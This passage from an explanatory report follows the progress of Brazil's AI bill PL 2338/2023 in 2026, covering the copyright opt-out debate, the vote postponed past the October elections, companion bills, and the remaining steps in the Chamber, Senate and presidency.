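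An opt-out would make item IV much easier to satisfy, since a developer could show that its software had followed the robots.txt files on the sites it visited. But a novelist cannot control the robots.txt file of a site that hosts a pirated copy of her book, and a new file does not affect copies that a developer has already collected. A licensing rule would protect her better, but large laboratories could afford it more easily than a company like WideLabs. The question was still open on 3 August 2026, when Congress's advisory council on communication debated payment for journalists and others whose material is used by AI tools (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026).

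### The vote slips past the elections

Rodrigues and colleagues had expected the committee's report in December 2025, but Ribeiro was still writing it in early June 2026. At a forum in Lisbon that month, he argued for a "living law", according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). If he means a law that regulators can update, he may leave more of the detail of articles 29 to 33 to the ANPD.

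On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins reports three reasons: the unfinished report, the need to talk to the Senate, and a blocked agenda. Overdue provisional measures and urgent bills from the president can hold up other votes. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that a week later Ribeiro ruled out adding tax and other incentives for data centres to the bill, and that he wanted Congress to handle them in a separate proposal.

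In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Companies still had to follow the Superior Electoral Court's AI rules for the 2026 campaign. Since 2024 the court has banned deepfakes in campaign material and required labels on other AI-made content. Those rules address one of the dangers behind article 31, but they govern election campaigning and do not require developers to test image generators before release.

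### Two other bills

The government has its own bill to create the SIA, the network of regulators. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) describes this bill as a companion to PL 2338/2023. A bill from the president should remove the constitutional doubt that probably led the Senate to authorise the network rather than create it. Deputies also have to keep the two texts consistent. If the companion bill divided powers differently from the main bill, developers might not know who could waive their duties under article 33. If it passed later, the ANPD might have to supervise general models without the rest of the network.

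In June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a different proposal, on the rights of AI consumers. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), it requires transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination. Chatbot subscribers are consumers, so these duties would probably apply to chatbot providers. A laboratory that sells API access only to businesses has a better argument that it is exempt.

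Deletion would cause the most trouble, because a provider can quickly erase a customer's stored conversations but not their influence on a model it has already trained. The audits would let regulators check for discrimination in some general chatbots that aren't high-risk, but wouldn't cover whether those chatbots help with cyberattacks or weapons.

### The remaining steps

After the committee, the main bill goes to the full Chamber. Deputies can also approve an urgency request and vote without waiting for the committee, in which case the rapporteur presents a report on the floor. What happens next depends on whether they change the Senate's text:

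| Decision in the Chamber | Next step | Consequence for articles 29 to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the text unchanged | The president signs or vetoes it | They become law with their drafting errors, unless the president vetoes them |
| Amend these articles | The Senate accepts or rejects the changes | Each change stands or falls as the Chamber wrote it |
| Delete these articles | The Senate accepts or rejects the deletion | Senators can restore them |
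| Reject the bill | None | They lapse with the rest of the bill |

The Senate can't write a third version when the bill returns. If the Chamber adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk, for instance, senators could keep it or restore their own definition, but they couldn't change it to 10^26. They can correct wording without changing the meaning, which might be enough to fix the mistaken cross-reference in article 29. The limits on what the Senate can change help explain why Motta wanted an agreement with it before the vote.

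The president then has 15 working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it. A partial veto must remove a whole article, paragraph, item or sub-item, so the president could veto article 30's item on energy use but couldn't delete the words "as appropriate and technically feasible" from the item on tests. Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each house.

The current Chamber's term ends on 31 January 2027, and under its rules the special committee ends with it. The bill survives, because the Chamber doesn't shelve bills that began in the Senate. The new deputies would have to set up another committee, possibly with another rapporteur, or take the bill straight to the floor.
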